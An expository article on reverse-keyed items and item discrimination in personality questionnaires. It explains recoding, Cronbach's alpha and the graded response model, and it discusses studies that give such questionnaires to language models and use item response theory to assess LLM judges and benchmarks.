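# Item discrimination and reverse-keyed items in questionnaires given to language models

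## What a questionnaire item measures and what it means to reverse one

A psychological questionnaire is a list of short statements, called items, and respondents mark how well each one describes them. Psychologists use the answers to estimate traits they cannot observe directly, such as how prone a person is to worry. Researchers now give the same questionnaires to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and publish the results as profiles that describe a model as, for example, agreeable or risk-averse. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, point out how much people already rely on such profiles, from safety assessments to studies in which models stand in for human participants.

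Many questionnaires include some items where agreement counts against the trait. Designers include these reverse-keyed items mainly to detect people who agree with whatever they read. In some surveys, though, reverse-keyed items have lower discrimination than the other items, meaning they distinguish less sharply between people. With language models, it is less clear what reverse-keyed items measure. They might separate models that really differ, or they might mostly reveal that some models answer toward one end of the scale whatever the item says.

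### Scoring a two-item scale

Neuroticism, roughly the tendency to feel anxious, angry or low, is one of the "Big Five" personality dimensions. Meyer and colleagues illustrate it with two items, "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". Suppose a questionnaire has only these two items, with answers from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researcher wants to know how neurotic the respondent is. This is a latent trait, an unobserved disposition written θ in formulas. "I worry about things" is forward-keyed because agreement indicates more of the trait, and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed because agreement indicates less.

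Researchers recode the reverse-keyed item before adding up the answers, because a 5 on one item and a 5 on the other have opposite meanings. They subtract the answer from 6, so a 5 becomes a 1, a 4 becomes a 2, and a 3 stays the same. The scoring instructions for the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public collection of personality items, give the same rule, but its answers run from "Very Inaccurate" to "Very Accurate".

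| Respondent | "I worry about things" | "I keep my cool" | Second answer, recoded | Scale score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious | 5 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Calm | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Agrees with everything | 5 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Always picks the middle | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Researchers use reverse-keyed items because some respondents agree with everything. On two forward-keyed neuroticism items, such a respondent would score 10, the maximum. Rensis Likert, after whom this kind of scale is named, suggested in 1932 that half the items should refer to the opposite pole, as Elek and colleagues (2025) recount in *Advancing the psychometrics of reverse-keyed items*. A scale with as many reverse-keyed as forward-keyed items is balanced. With one item of each kind, the respondent who agrees with everything scores 6, the same as someone who picked the middle option twice. That score doesn't reveal the respondent's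 real level of neuroticism, and a researcher has to check the raw answers to tell the two apart.

Questionnaires vary in their balance of forward- and reverse-keyed items. In the IPIP-NEO-300, a 300-item questionnaire for the Big Five, between 40% and 60% of the items for each trait are forward-keyed. When Johnson (2014) shortened it to 120 items, he mostly kept the items that correlated best with the rest of their scale and deliberately did not preserve the balance. The forward-keyed share rose from 55% to 71% for Neuroticism and fell from 40% to 29% for Agreeableness. Preserving the balance would have made the scales somewhat less reliable, and Johnson had seen little convincing evidence that response bias (a tendency to answer toward one end of the scale regardless of the item's content) matters much when measuring people's personalities.

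The reliability Johnson wanted to protect was Cronbach's alpha, the usual number for how well the items of a scale hang together. It builds on the inter-item correlation, which tells whether respondents who score high on one item also score high on another, once the researcher has recoded the reverse-keyed ones. With k items and an average correlation r̄ over all pairs,

$$\alpha = \frac{k\,\bar{r}}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar{r}}$$

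so alpha grows with the length of the scale as well as with the correlations. One IPIP scale for openness and intellect has 20 items, 12 of them forward-keyed, with an average correlation of only .22, and still reaches an alpha of .85. Two items with that same correlation would give .36.

You also can't tell from alpha why the items move together. Suppose three respondents ignore the content, and one always answers 5, one always 3, and one always 1. Their answers to two forward-keyed items correlate perfectly, and the scale looks excellent. If the same respondents answer the same way on "I worry about things" and the reverse-keyed "I keep my cool", their scores after recoding are 5 and 1, 3 and 3, and 1 and 5, and the correlation is −1.

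### Three properties that pass for "negative wording"

The literature often calls reverse-keyed items "negatively worded", which is misleading because some of them contain no negation. Steinmann, in *To Mix or Not to Mix Positively and Negatively Worded Items*, applies the term to "Mathematics is harder for me than for many of my classmates". Suárez-Alvarez, Pedrosa and colleagues (2018), in *Using reversed items in Likert scales*, describe a 20-item form as "negatively formulated" when 4 of the items use a negation and the other 16 use an expression with the opposite meaning.

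Calling an item "reversed" can refer to at least three properties: reverse keying, negation and unfavourable content. Keying is a relation between an item and a trait, so it flips when the researcher names the trait from the opposite end. For example, "Worry about things" is forward-keyed on an IPIP scale for anxiety but reverse-keyed in a 50-item IPIP questionnaire that measures emotional stability instead. A negated item contains a word such as "not" or "never". An item has unfavourable content if agreeing with it makes the respondent look bad. Any of these properties can occur without the other two, as some IPIP items show.

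| Item | Scale | Reverse-keyed | Negated | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Am relaxed most of the time" | Anxiety | yes | no | no |
| "Would never cheat on my taxes" | Responsibility | no | yes | no |
| "Find it easy to manipulate others" | Machiavellianism | no | no | yes |
| "Am not easily bothered by things" | Anxiety | yes | yes | no |
| "Cheat to get ahead" | Responsibility | yes | no | yes |
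| "Don't think laws apply to me" | Responsibility | yes | yes | yes |

The keys are IPIP's own. The last column is a judgement, and someone who is proud of manipulating others would fill it in differently.

The distinction matters because each property distorts the answers of a different kind of respondent. Someone who overlooks "not" and "never" will misanswer both the item about taxes and "Am not easily bothered by things", even though one is forward-keyed and the other reverse-keyed. Someone with a bias toward agreement (acquiescence) says yes to all six items. Someone who wants to look good (social desirability) says yes to never cheating on taxes and no to cheating to get ahead, and is scored as a responsible person with perfectly consistent answers.

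Some scales can't distinguish between respondents who disagree for different reasons. The IPIP's Negative Valence scale has ten items, such as "Demand attention" and "Talk mainly about myself", all forward-keyed and unflattering. A respondent who disagrees with everything, one who is protecting a reputation, and one who really lacks the trait all get the lowest possible score.

Earlier work had found that language models handle negation unreliably, which made it an obvious possible cause of their odd answers to reverse-keyed items. Meyer and colleagues correlated 56 models' average answers to forward-keyed items in the IPIP-NEO-300 with their average answers to reverse-keyed items. When they repeated this using only reverse-keyed items without a negation, the correlations for the five traits changed by between −0.03 and +0.08. Negation therefore explains at most a small part of these models'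 odd answers.

### Answers that look inconsistent and are not

Suárez-Alvarez and colleagues describe two ways to reverse an item. "I consider myself a good person" can become "I do not consider myself a good person" or "I consider myself a bad person". They then ask whether "I am not a good person" means the same as "I am a bad person". The meanings are not quite the same, but recoding doesn't account for the difference. It gives strong disagreement with a reverse-keyed item the same score as strong agreement with a forward-keyed one.

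Elek and colleagues turn this into a more general objection. A happiness scale might include "I am happy" and, as its reversal, "I am sad". A person in a flat, ordinary mood may well reject both and answer 2 each time. After recoding, the scores are 2 and 4, so the person appears somewhat unhappy on one item and somewhat happy on the other. A statistical model in which the two items mirror each other has to count this difference as some kind of error. But the person has not contradicted themselves, because someone can be neither happy nor sad.

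Logicians call "alive" and "dead" contradictories because exactly one is true of any animal. They call "small" and "large" contraries because they cannot both be true of the same thing, but can both be false. Elek and colleagues think questionnaire authors very often pick contraries but score them as if they were contradictories.

Elek and colleagues take their clearest illustration from Kam and colleagues (2021), who asked people about their height. Tall people agree with "I am tall" and reject "I am short", and short people do the opposite, as the scoring rule assumes, but people of average height reject both. Their answers don't fit the ordinary linear factor model, which explains answers by a latent trait and assumes that agreement rises or falls steadily as the trait increases. If there are many such people, the analysis tends to produce a second factor, as though "tall" and "short"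 items measured two separate things. Elek and colleagues add that the problem shrinks considerably in models that treat the answers as ordered categories instead of as numbers on an evenly spaced scale.

Negating an item does not solve the problem either. "I am not very happy" fits someone in a neutral mood as well as someone who is miserable. In everyday speech, people often take "not big" to mean "small", but they do this more readily with some adjectives than with others, so two negated items that look alike can fall at different points on the scale.

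This excuse covers a respondent who rejects both "I am tall" and "I am short", but not one who agrees with both, since nobody is tall and short at once. With "I am not tall" and "I am not short", agreeing with both is consistent and rejecting both is a contradiction. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) report in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* that the models they tested, which are now several generations old, often agreed with both an item for extraversion and an item for introversion.

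Few pairs of real items are opposites as clear as "tall" and "short". Someone who worries a lot but never raises their voice can accurately agree with both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". Steinmann makes a similar point about a mathematics scale that contains "My teacher tells me I am good at mathematics" and the reverse-scored item "Mathematics makes me nervous".

Elek and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence yet for their linguistic hypotheses and that inattention can produce the same answers. They also don't want to abolish reverse-keyed items. If a scale has only forward-keyed items, a researcher who sees someone reject "I am outgoing" cannot tell whether that person is an introvert or merely average. They object to concluding too quickly that a respondent made a mistake because an answer doesn't fit the statistical model. Researchers can make this inference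 just as easily when the respondent is a language model.

### How a language model fills in a questionnaire

Researchers usually send the model a prompt containing an instruction, one item and the permitted answers, then record the reply. Sühr and colleagues, for instance, asked for a single letter or number and ended the prompt with "Answer:". Some choices in this procedure can affect the result.

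A researcher can start a new conversation for every item, as Meyer and colleagues did in their main analysis, or keep one conversation running so that the model sees the earlier items and its answers. A running conversation is closer to what a person experiences. It also lets the model match new answers to old ones, so some of the consistency among its answers may come from seeing the earlier ones.

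The researcher must also decide how to read the answer. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability. The researcher can let the model write out its answer, or can look up the probabilities of the permitted answers and rescale them to sum to one. Sühr and colleagues used the probabilities for Llama 2, a model from Meta whose internals are open to inspection. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, they used the written answer and scored any reply outside the permitted answers as a 3, which treats a refusal as a neutral opinion. Meyer and colleagues avoided this problem for their open models by restricting the output to valid answers. They also tested ten conditions that varied the context, the way of reading the answer and the order of the options. The link they had found between an instrument's share of reverse-keyed items and its internal consistency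 held in all ten.

### Many models or many personas

Correlations, alpha and discrimination need a respondent population, meaning a set of respondents who differ from one another. One model filling in a questionnaire once is a single respondent, and asking it again adds little because its answers barely change. Sühr and colleagues tried GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at three temperatures (the setting that controls how random the output is) and found no variation on most items, so they had nothing to analyse. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports correlations of .965 or more between repeated runs of its questionnaire.

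One solution is to use many models, each answering as itself. Meyer and colleagues used 56, counting the small and large versions of Llama 3.1 as two respondents because they were trained separately. They argue that a model's default behaviour matters most for its actual use, but concede that nobody has settled what an "individual" model is. However, 56 is very few compared with the 20,993 people in their human sample, and models from the same developer may not be independent of each other. In the 25-model study just mentioned, removing OpenAI's four models badly distorted one of the five factors. Its similarity to the original fell to .61, where 1 would mean an identical pattern.

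The other way is to have one model answer under many personas. Sühr and colleagues put one of 100 short descriptions of fictional people before the questions. One described a vegan with a marketing job who does yoga every day. They also tried a variant without personas, in which they fixed the model's first answer at one of the five options and let it answer the rest. Personas take little effort to produce, so a researcher can have as many as the statistics require.

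An item can separate personas well without separating models. Suppose one model plays a nervous student and then an unflappable surgeon, and responds to "I keep my cool" with a 1 as the student and a 5 as the surgeon. The item separates the two personas as sharply as any item could. But if ten models answer it as themselves and all pick 4, it doesn't separate the models at all. Differences between personas show whether a model can carry a described character through to its answers, while differences between models show whether they vary when they answer as themselves.

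If a response bias toward agreement belongs to the model, all its personas may share it to much the same degree, and a constant shared by all respondents doesn't affect correlations. But the bias can vary between models, which creates differences between respondents when each respondent is a different model. A reverse-keyed item could therefore work well across a thousand personas of one model and still fail across fifty models.

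A claim that an item separates *models* therefore needs either models as respondents or an argument that results from personas carry over to models. That argument would have to establish measurement invariance, which means that items relate to the trait in the same way in both populations. Sühr and colleagues explain it with samples from Boston and San Francisco. Psychologists check for invariance even between populations that similar, and a model's personas presumably differ much more from a set of different models.

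## Item discrimination in the graded response model

Researchers can use item response theory to measure how well an item separates personas and compare that with how well it separates language models. Item response theory is a family of statistical models that predict each answer from the respondent's latent trait and a few properties of the item. Much of its vocabulary comes from ability testing, where answers are right or wrong. The version for rating scales is the graded response model, which Samejima (1969) set out in *Estimation of Latent Ability Using a Response Pattern of Graded Scores*.

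### From a yes-or-no item to five categories

Suppose respondents can only answer yes or no to "I worry about things". The two-parameter logistic model gives the probability of a yes as

$$P(\text{yes}\mid\theta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-\tau)}}$$

where θ is the respondent's neuroticism, τ is the item's threshold and a is its discrimination. (Many authors, including Samejima, write b for the threshold.) A respondent whose trait lies exactly at the threshold says yes half the time. Above the threshold the probability climbs toward 1 and below it falls toward 0, along an S-shaped curve. The larger a is, the steeper the curve.

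Gilbert, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Polytomous Explanatory Item Response Models for Item Discrimination*, describe the discrimination *a* as the increase in the log-odds of a yes when the trait rises by one standard deviation. The odds are the probability of a yes divided by the probability of a no. With *a* = 2, a rise of one standard deviation multiplies the odds by 7.4; with *a* = 1.4, it multiplies them by 4.1. If the threshold is at 0, respondents at θ = −1 and θ = +1 say yes 12% and 88% of the time when *a* = 2, but 20% and 80% of the time when *a* = 1.4.

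Samejima's extension to more than two categories starts from the observation that you can turn any graded item into a yes-or-no item by choosing a cut-off. With answers from 1 to 5 there are four cut-offs: is the answer at least 2, at least 3, at least 4, or 5? Each gets its own logistic curve with its own threshold, and all four share one discrimination:

$$P(y\ge k\mid\theta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-\tau_k)}},\qquad k=2,3,4,5$$

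The probability of one particular answer is the difference between neighbouring curves:

$$P(y=k\mid\theta)=P(y\ge k\mid\theta)-P(y\ge k+1\mid\theta)$$

Every answer is at least 1 and none is above 5, so the first cumulative probability is 1 and the last is 0.

In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) explain a by supposing that the respondent first forms a continuous impression, equal to θ plus random noise, and then reports the category into which it falls. The thresholds are the borders between categories. The noise has a standard deviation of π/(a√3) in units of the trait's standard deviation, so items with lower discrimination are noisier. The noise is 0.91 when a = 2 and 1.30 when a = 1.4. The correlation between impression and trait is the loading from factor analysis, a/√(a² + π²/3), which is 0.74 for the first of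 these items and 0.61 for the second.

The assumption of a shared discrimination can fail. Samejima justified it for problems that a person solves by one homogeneous line of thought, and checked it on reasoning items that 883 pupils near Tokyo had taken in 1960. Of three items in the monograph, two fitted fairly well and one did not, perhaps because solving it took several kinds of reasoning. The assumption could also fail for a rating scale. If choosing "agree" over "neutral" depends on the trait, but choosing "strongly agree" over "agree" depends mostly on a preference for strong wording, no single a describes the item.

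### A worked item

The item "I worry about things" might have thresholds of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and a discrimination of a = 2. For a fairly anxious respondent at θ = +1, the probabilities of answering at least 2, 3, 4 and 5 are then 0.993, 0.953, 0.731 and 0.269. The probability of answering exactly 4 is therefore 0.731 − 0.269 = 0.462. The table below gives the probabilities of the other answers, calculated the same way, and includes a calm respondent at θ = −1 and a less discriminating item with a = 1.4.

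| a | θ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 27% | 46% | 22% | 4% | 1% | 2.05 |
| 2 | +1 | 1% | 4% | 22% | 46% | 27% | 3.95 |
| 1.4 | −1 | 33% | 34% | 22% | 8% | 3% | 2.14 |
| 1.4 | +1 | 3% | 8% | 22% | 34% | 33% | 3.86 |

A discrimination of 1.4 is 30% below 2. Gilbert and colleagues estimate about the same reduction for negatively framed items in one survey of young children.

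When a drops from 2 to 1.4, the gap between the calm and the anxious respondent's average answers shrinks by only 9%, from 1.89 points to 1.72. But the answers scatter more around those averages, and the calm respondent gives a higher answer than the anxious one 8% of the time, up from 3%. A researcher who compares only average answers will therefore underestimate how much worse the item with a = 1.4 is.

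### Why a 30% loss costs half the information

Fisher information measures how precisely an answer estimates θ. For a yes-or-no item with discrimination a, it is a²P(1 − P), where P is the probability of a yes. At the threshold P is one half, so the information is a²/4, which is 1.00 for a = 2 and 0.49 for a = 1.4. A 30% drop in discrimination therefore removes about half the information at the threshold.

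For a graded item the formula has one term per category:

$$I(\theta)=\sum_{k=1}^{5}\frac{\left(P_k'(\theta)\right)^2}{P_k(\theta)}$$

P_k is the probability of answer k, and P_k′ is its slope with respect to θ. Every slope contains a factor a, so the sum contains a². The rule is only approximate because a also changes the probabilities. For the worked item, information falls from 1.17 to 0.61 at θ = 0 and from 1.16 to 0.60 at θ = +1, leaving 52% and 51% of the original values.

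The rule does not hold far from the thresholds. At θ = +3, the stronger item has an information of 0.18 and the weaker one 0.19, because nearly everyone that anxious answers 5 on the stronger item. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) describes the same pattern for test questions given to language models, where information is highest and discrimination matters most when a question's difficulty is close to the model's ability.

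The total information from a set of items is the sum of the information from each item. Sigfrid, Fackle-Fornius and Miller (2026) explain in *Optimized questionnaire item selection for tracking the progression of motor symptoms* that the standard error of an estimated θ is one divided by the square root of this total. For a respondent at θ = 0, ten copies of the stronger item give a standard error of 0.29, compared with 0.40 for ten copies of the weaker one. About 19 copies of the weaker item would be needed to match ten of the stronger.

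Samejima also proved that splitting a category in two never reduces an item's information. The gain can be large. If the researcher records only whether the answer was at least 4, the information from the stronger item drops from 1.16 to 0.18 for the calm respondent at θ = −1, because the distinction between 1, 2 and 3 is gone. The same loss occurs when respondents avoid most of the scale.

### Estimating a and τ from answers

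Samejima's monograph treats the item parameters as known. In practice, the researcher has only a table of answers and must estimate these parameters without knowing any respondent's trait level.

Marginal maximum likelihood gets around this by averaging over the trait. It assumes that θ follows a normal distribution φ in the population and chooses the values of a and τ that make the observed answers most probable:

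$$L=\prod_{j}\int\Big[\prod_{i}P(y_{ij}\mid\theta)\Big]\,\phi(\theta)\,d\theta$$

where y_ij is respondent j's answer to item i. Software usually finds the maximum by going back and forth. It starts with a guess at the item parameters, calculates how plausible each trait level is for each respondent, uses those plausibilities to improve the item parameters, and repeats. The inner product relies on local independence, the assumption that a respondent's answers are unrelated once θ is known. A tendency to agree violates it, since it links answers in a way that θ does not explain.

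The Bayesian alternative adds a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible different parameter values are before seeing the data. Bürkner (2019) shows how to do this with free software in *Bayesian Item Response Modeling in R with brms and Stan*. An algorithm called Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws thousands of parameter sets compatible with both the answers and the prior, and their spread measures the uncertainty. Bürkner prefers to give the items a common prior whose width the data determine. This pulls extreme estimates toward the average item, which protects against noise in a small sample but also makes a truly weak item look more ordinary.

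Both methods need a unit for θ. If you double every trait value and every threshold and halve every discrimination, a(θ − τ) stays the same, and so does every predicted answer, so you can't tell the two versions apart from the data. Samejima regarded the origin and unit of the scale as arbitrary. Researchers usually give θ a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 among the respondents in the sample.

The common advice is to have at least 1,000 respondents when fitting the graded response model, though Ikeda (2026) notes in *A Monte Carlo simulation study of sample size requirements* that such advice often comes from expert consensus and not from tests. In simulations of scales with several traits, Jiang, Wang and Weiss (2016) found 500 respondents enough in most cases and 1,000 necessary with 240 items (*Sample Size Requirements for Estimation of Item Parameters*). For a single trait, *Game Addiction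 Scale Assessment Through a Nationally Representative Sample* mentions earlier guidelines of 250, 375 and around 500, and *A 13-item Health of the Nation Outcome Scale (HoNOS-13)* cites a finding that 200 can suffice. In *Parameter Recovery with Marginal Maximum Likelihood and Markov Chain Monte Carlo Estimation* (2018), which used a closely related statistical model, the error in discrimination fell significantly from 500 to 1,000 respondents and again from 1,000 to 2,000.

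The 56 language models in Meyer and colleagues' study are far fewer than any of these numbers. Errors shrink roughly with the square root of the sample size, so estimates from 56 respondents have about three times the error of estimates from 500. In Bürkner's example, 316 people answer 24 items about verbal aggression, and the plausible range for a single item's discrimination still runs from roughly 1 to 2. That is too wide to reliably distinguish an item with a = 2 from one with a = 1.4. Comparing the average discrimination of many reverse-keyed items with that of many forward-keyed items is easier, because some of the error cancels out.

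In *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analyse a larger sample of 1,348 language models from a public leaderboard. But the sample includes different fine-tuned versions of the same underlying model, which are unlikely to be independent.

### When nearly everyone gives the same answer

If all respondents answer 1, the item contributes nothing, and any discrimination fits equally well provided that the lowest threshold is far enough above everyone. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* (2025), a study of students who took a test written by a language model, could use only the 17 exam questions on which the students' results varied. On one of the study's rating items, nobody chose 4 or 5, so two of the item's four thresholds have no estimate.

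An item with almost no variation is more misleading, because the software does return an estimate of a. Suppose 56 language models all have θ = −3, far below the human average, and answer the worked item, which has a = 2. Each answers 1 with 95% probability, so about three will give another answer by chance. The estimate of a then depends on whether those three happen to score a little higher on the other items.

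The number of answers in a category matters more than the percentage. In the data that Sigfrid and colleagues use on the symptoms of Parkinson's disease, 64% of the ratings are in the lowest of five categories and only 0.3% in the highest. But there are over 755,000 ratings of 34 items, so the average item still has nearly 70 ratings in the top category. With 56 respondents, the same percentage would probably leave an item with none. Gilbert and colleagues stabilise the estimates for sparse categories by requiring the distances between thresholds to be the same for every item on a survey. This helps when the items share their response options, but it assumes that respondents use those options in the same way on every item.

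### The same item in a population with less spread

Fixing the variance of θ at 1 makes discrimination relative to the respondents. Suppose a second population has a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ on the first population's scale. Writing θ = μ + σθ′, where θ′ is the trait on the second population's own scale, gives

$$a(\theta-\tau)=a\sigma\left(\theta'-\frac{\tau-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

so the discrimination in the second population is aσ. If people have a standard deviation of 1 and language models one of 0.3, an item with a = 2 among people has a = 0.6 among models, and its loading falls from 0.74 to 0.31. The item and the way respondents answer it are exactly as before. The models just don't differ much.

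Low discrimination among language models has at least two explanations. The item may be less strongly related to the trait in models than in people, or the models may be nearly alike on the trait. A researcher can't tell which from the estimate alone. To put people and models on one scale, they would need items with measurement invariance.

The ratio of reverse-keyed to forward-keyed discrimination avoids this difficulty. Less spread in the trait multiplies every item's discrimination by the same σ, so the ratio stays the same. If reverse-keyed items have 70% of the discrimination of forward-keyed items among people but only 20% among models, a narrower spread doesn't explain the difference.

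There is some evidence that the order of items by discrimination differs between models and people, which a difference in spread alone should not cause. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) tested 42 language models, in 168 combinations of model and prompt, on reading comprehension questions whose discrimination among people was already known. It measured each question's discrimination among the models with a simpler index, based on how closely success on the question is associated with success on the rest of the test. Within a given level of language proficiency, the rank correlation with human discrimination was only 0.231. Some of the mismatch may come from estimation error and from questions that are too easy for the models, since this index depends on difficulty. The questions also had correct answers, unlike statements about oneself.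 Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an item which separates people well will also separate models well.

### Models as respondents and models as judges

Papers on language models also use the graded response model to study models as judges, a use that is easy to confuse with the first. Developers often have one language model grade the output of another, for instance by rating a summary from 1 to 5. Choi and colleagues study how consistent such judges are by giving a judge the same rating task in four wordings: the original prompt and versions with typing errors, extra line breaks or some synonyms. In their analysis, θ is the quality of the text, and each wording has its own discrimination.

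| What gives the answers | θ describes | a describes |
|---|---|---|
| Many people, or many language models answering as themselves | each person or model | a questionnaire item |
| One language model with many personas | each persona | a questionnaire item, as that model answers it |
| One language model rating many texts | each text | a wording of the rating prompt |

A high *a* in the last row means that a judge's ratings closely track differences between texts. It does not show whether language models differ from one another in any disposition. It also does not prove that the judge is right, because the estimate of quality comes from the same judge's four sets of ratings. A judge that always preferred longer texts could be very consistent. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not capture such biases, and they compare the judges with human raters in a separate step.

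They do not compare discriminations and thresholds between judges, because some judges use the whole scale and others only part of it. On a five-point scale, a judge that never gives a 1 or a 2 has two thresholds, while a judge that uses every score has four. The same problem arises in questionnaires when language models avoid parts of the scale.

Choi and colleagues calculate a reliability, the share of variation in estimated quality that reflects real differences rather than estimation error, and treat low values as a limitation of the judge. When seven models rated whether replies in a conversation were understandable, the reliabilities ranged from 0.34 to 0.53, all below the conventional threshold of 0.7. But if nearly all the replies were understandable, even an excellent judge would have had few differences to detect. Since all seven models did badly on this one criterion, a lack of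 variation in the replies is at least as plausible an explanation as a weakness in the judges.

### What a negative discrimination means

Nothing in the formula requires a to be positive. With a negative a, the probability of a high answer falls as the trait rises, which is how a reverse-keyed item should behave before recoding. A recoded answer, 6 − y, is at least k exactly when the original answer y is below 7 − k, so

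$$P(6-y\ge k\mid\theta)=1-P(y\ge 7-k\mid\theta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{a(\theta-\tau_{7-k})}}$$

Recoding a reverse-keyed item changes its discrimination from a to −a and reverses the order of its thresholds. If "I keep my cool" has a = −2 as an indicator of neuroticism, it has a = +2 after recoding.

If an item's discrimination is still negative after recoding, respondents who score higher on the trait according to the other items tend to score lower on this one. The researcher may have made a mistake in the key, many respondents may have misread the item, or their answers may depend more on response bias than on the trait, as with the three respondents who always answered 5, 3 or 1.

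Many analyses can't produce this warning because they force every discrimination to be positive. They do this because reversing the sign of every a, along with the signs of all the traits and thresholds, leaves the predictions unchanged, so the software can't distinguish a neuroticism scale from a calmness scale. Bürkner solves this by estimating the logarithm of a, which guarantees a positive value. That is sensible for the aggression data, where a yes always means endorsing aggressive behaviour. Gilbert and colleagues do the same after recoding. Choi and colleagues, and *Human- vs. AI-generated tests* (2025), use priors with the same effect.

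Fixing the sign of one item, however, is enough to set the scale's direction. Fixing the sign of every item also assumes that none of them run the wrong way. If an item's true discrimination is −1 after recoding, a positive-only model can at best estimate a value close to 0, which makes the reversed item look weak. Choi and colleagues use a prior that puts 95% of its weight between 0.38 and 2.66 and less than 0.1% below 0.2. With few respondents, such a prior could pull the estimate for a reversed item higher, to a modest but respectable value.

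Exams for language models have the same problem. Luo and colleagues point out that a two-parameter model with positive discriminations implies that whichever language model is better overall has the higher chance of success on every question. Their data contradict this. Of two language models that differed by only seven correct answers out of 5,761, one did better on questions about the order of adjectives and the other did better on questions about logical deduction.

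The same data include 250 questions about navigation that resemble a balanced questionnaire, with "Yes" the correct answer to 105 and "No" to 145. Marking "No" as correct works like recoding, since a language model that always said "Yes" would get the first group right and the second wrong. When Luo and colleagues fitted a statistical model that allows particular language models to do better on particular items, the two groups of questions separated. They caution that questions with different answers may also differ in content.

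Wrong answer keys are a simpler case, because a question with the wrong answer marked as correct penalises the models that get it right. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used the answers of 114 models to search for such errors in seven benchmarks, and 95% of the 200 items it ranked as most suspicious had problems.

A researcher can detect hidden reversals by allowing discrimination estimates to be negative, or by correlating each recoded item with the sum of the others before fitting the model. If only one item is negative, that item is probably faulty. If the forward-keyed items are all positive and the recoded reverse-keyed items are all negative, the estimated θ mostly reflects the tendency to agree, rather than neuroticism or whatever other trait the questionnaire was meant to measure.

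## Negative wording and discrimination in human respondents

*Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales*, a set of guidelines for questionnaire developers, recommends using reversed items sparingly, partly on the grounds that negatively worded items have significantly lower discrimination. Studies of human respondents are less consistent than the guidelines imply. Some found that negatively worded items had much lower discrimination, others found hardly any loss, and at least one found higher discrimination.

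### From an item's features to its discrimination

Researchers who design ability tests have long asked a similar question, namely why some problems are harder than others. In the linear logistic test model, which Fischer introduced in 1973, the difficulty of an item is a weighted sum:

$$\tau_i=\sum_j w_{ij}\,\eta_j$$

Here η_j is the difficulty of one mental operation and w_ij is the number of times item i requires it. An arithmetic problem with two carries and one negative number would have a difficulty of 2η_carry + η_negative. A test of 40 such problems may then need only a few parameters instead of 40 separate difficulties. Wilson and De Boeck, in *Descriptive and explanatory item response models*, call such models explanatory. A descriptive model gives each item its own difficulty without explaining it. Baghaei and Kubinger, in *Linear Logistic Test Modeling with R*, list one use of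 the model as finding features that make an item harder but are unrelated to the ability being measured. The wording of a questionnaire item could be such a feature.

Fischer's model extends the Rasch model, in which all items have the same discrimination, so it can explain where an item lies on the trait but not how sharply the item separates respondents. It also has no error term for item difficulty, so two items with the same features must have exactly the same difficulty. This is a strong assumption for questionnaire items, since "Bullies others" and "Gets embarrassed easily" may be keyed in the same direction but have little else in common.

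Gilbert and colleagues remove both restrictions. They start from the graded response model and add an equation for the discrimination of item i:

$$\ln(a_i)=\gamma_0+\gamma_1\cdot\text{negative}_i+\zeta_i$$

The variable negative_i is 1 for a reverse-keyed item and 0 for a forward-keyed one. For an average forward-keyed item the last two terms are zero, so its discrimination is e^γ0. The coefficient γ1 is the difference in log a between the two kinds of item, so reverse-keyed items have e^γ1 times the discrimination of forward-keyed ones. For example, a γ1 of −0.36 gives a multiplier of 0.70, which is a 30% loss of discrimination. The residual ζ_i covers everything else that makes item i discriminate more or less than others with the same keying. It follows a normal distribution whose standard deviation is estimated from the data.

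A parallel equation does the same for the item's location, so reverse-keyed items can have higher or lower thresholds as a group. This separates how many respondents endorse an item from how sharply the item distinguishes between them, two properties that are easy to confuse.

Fitting everything together carries the uncertainty about each item through to γ1. Fitting an ordinary graded response model first and then comparing the two average discriminations would treat the estimates as exact. The residual also makes the precision of γ1 depend on the number of items as well as the number of respondents, so a thousand respondents cannot make up for having only six items of one kind.

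### Four surveys of preschool children

Gilbert and colleagues applied their model to existing data on 1,000 American children aged 3 to 5. Adults rated the children on four surveys, mostly by how often each child behaves in a certain way. On the Emotion Regulation Checklist, "Is able to delay gratification" is forward-keyed and "Exhibits wide mood swings" is reverse-keyed.

| Survey | Forward-keyed items | Reverse-keyed items | γ1 (standard error) | Change in discrimination |
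|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion Regulation Checklist (ERC) | 9 | 14 | +0.155 (0.10) | +17% |
| Preschool Learning Behaviors Scale (PLBS) | 6 | 23 | −0.150 (0.10) | −14% |
| Social Competence and Behavior Evaluation (SCBE) | 10 | 20 | −0.261 (0.09) | −23% |
| Social Skills Improvement System (SSIS) | 46 | 30 | −0.401 (0.05) | −33% |

The 95% intervals for the ERC and the PLBS include zero, so only the SCBE and the SSIS show a clear loss of discrimination. On the SSIS, the average discrimination is 1.78 for forward-keyed items and 1.20 for reverse-keyed items. The residual standard deviation across items is 0.226 on the log scale, so about two thirds of forward-keyed items should fall between 1.42 and 2.24, and about two thirds of reverse-keyed items between 0.95 and 1.50. These ranges overlap slightly, and the better reverse-keyed items discriminate about as well as the weaker forward-keyed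 ones.

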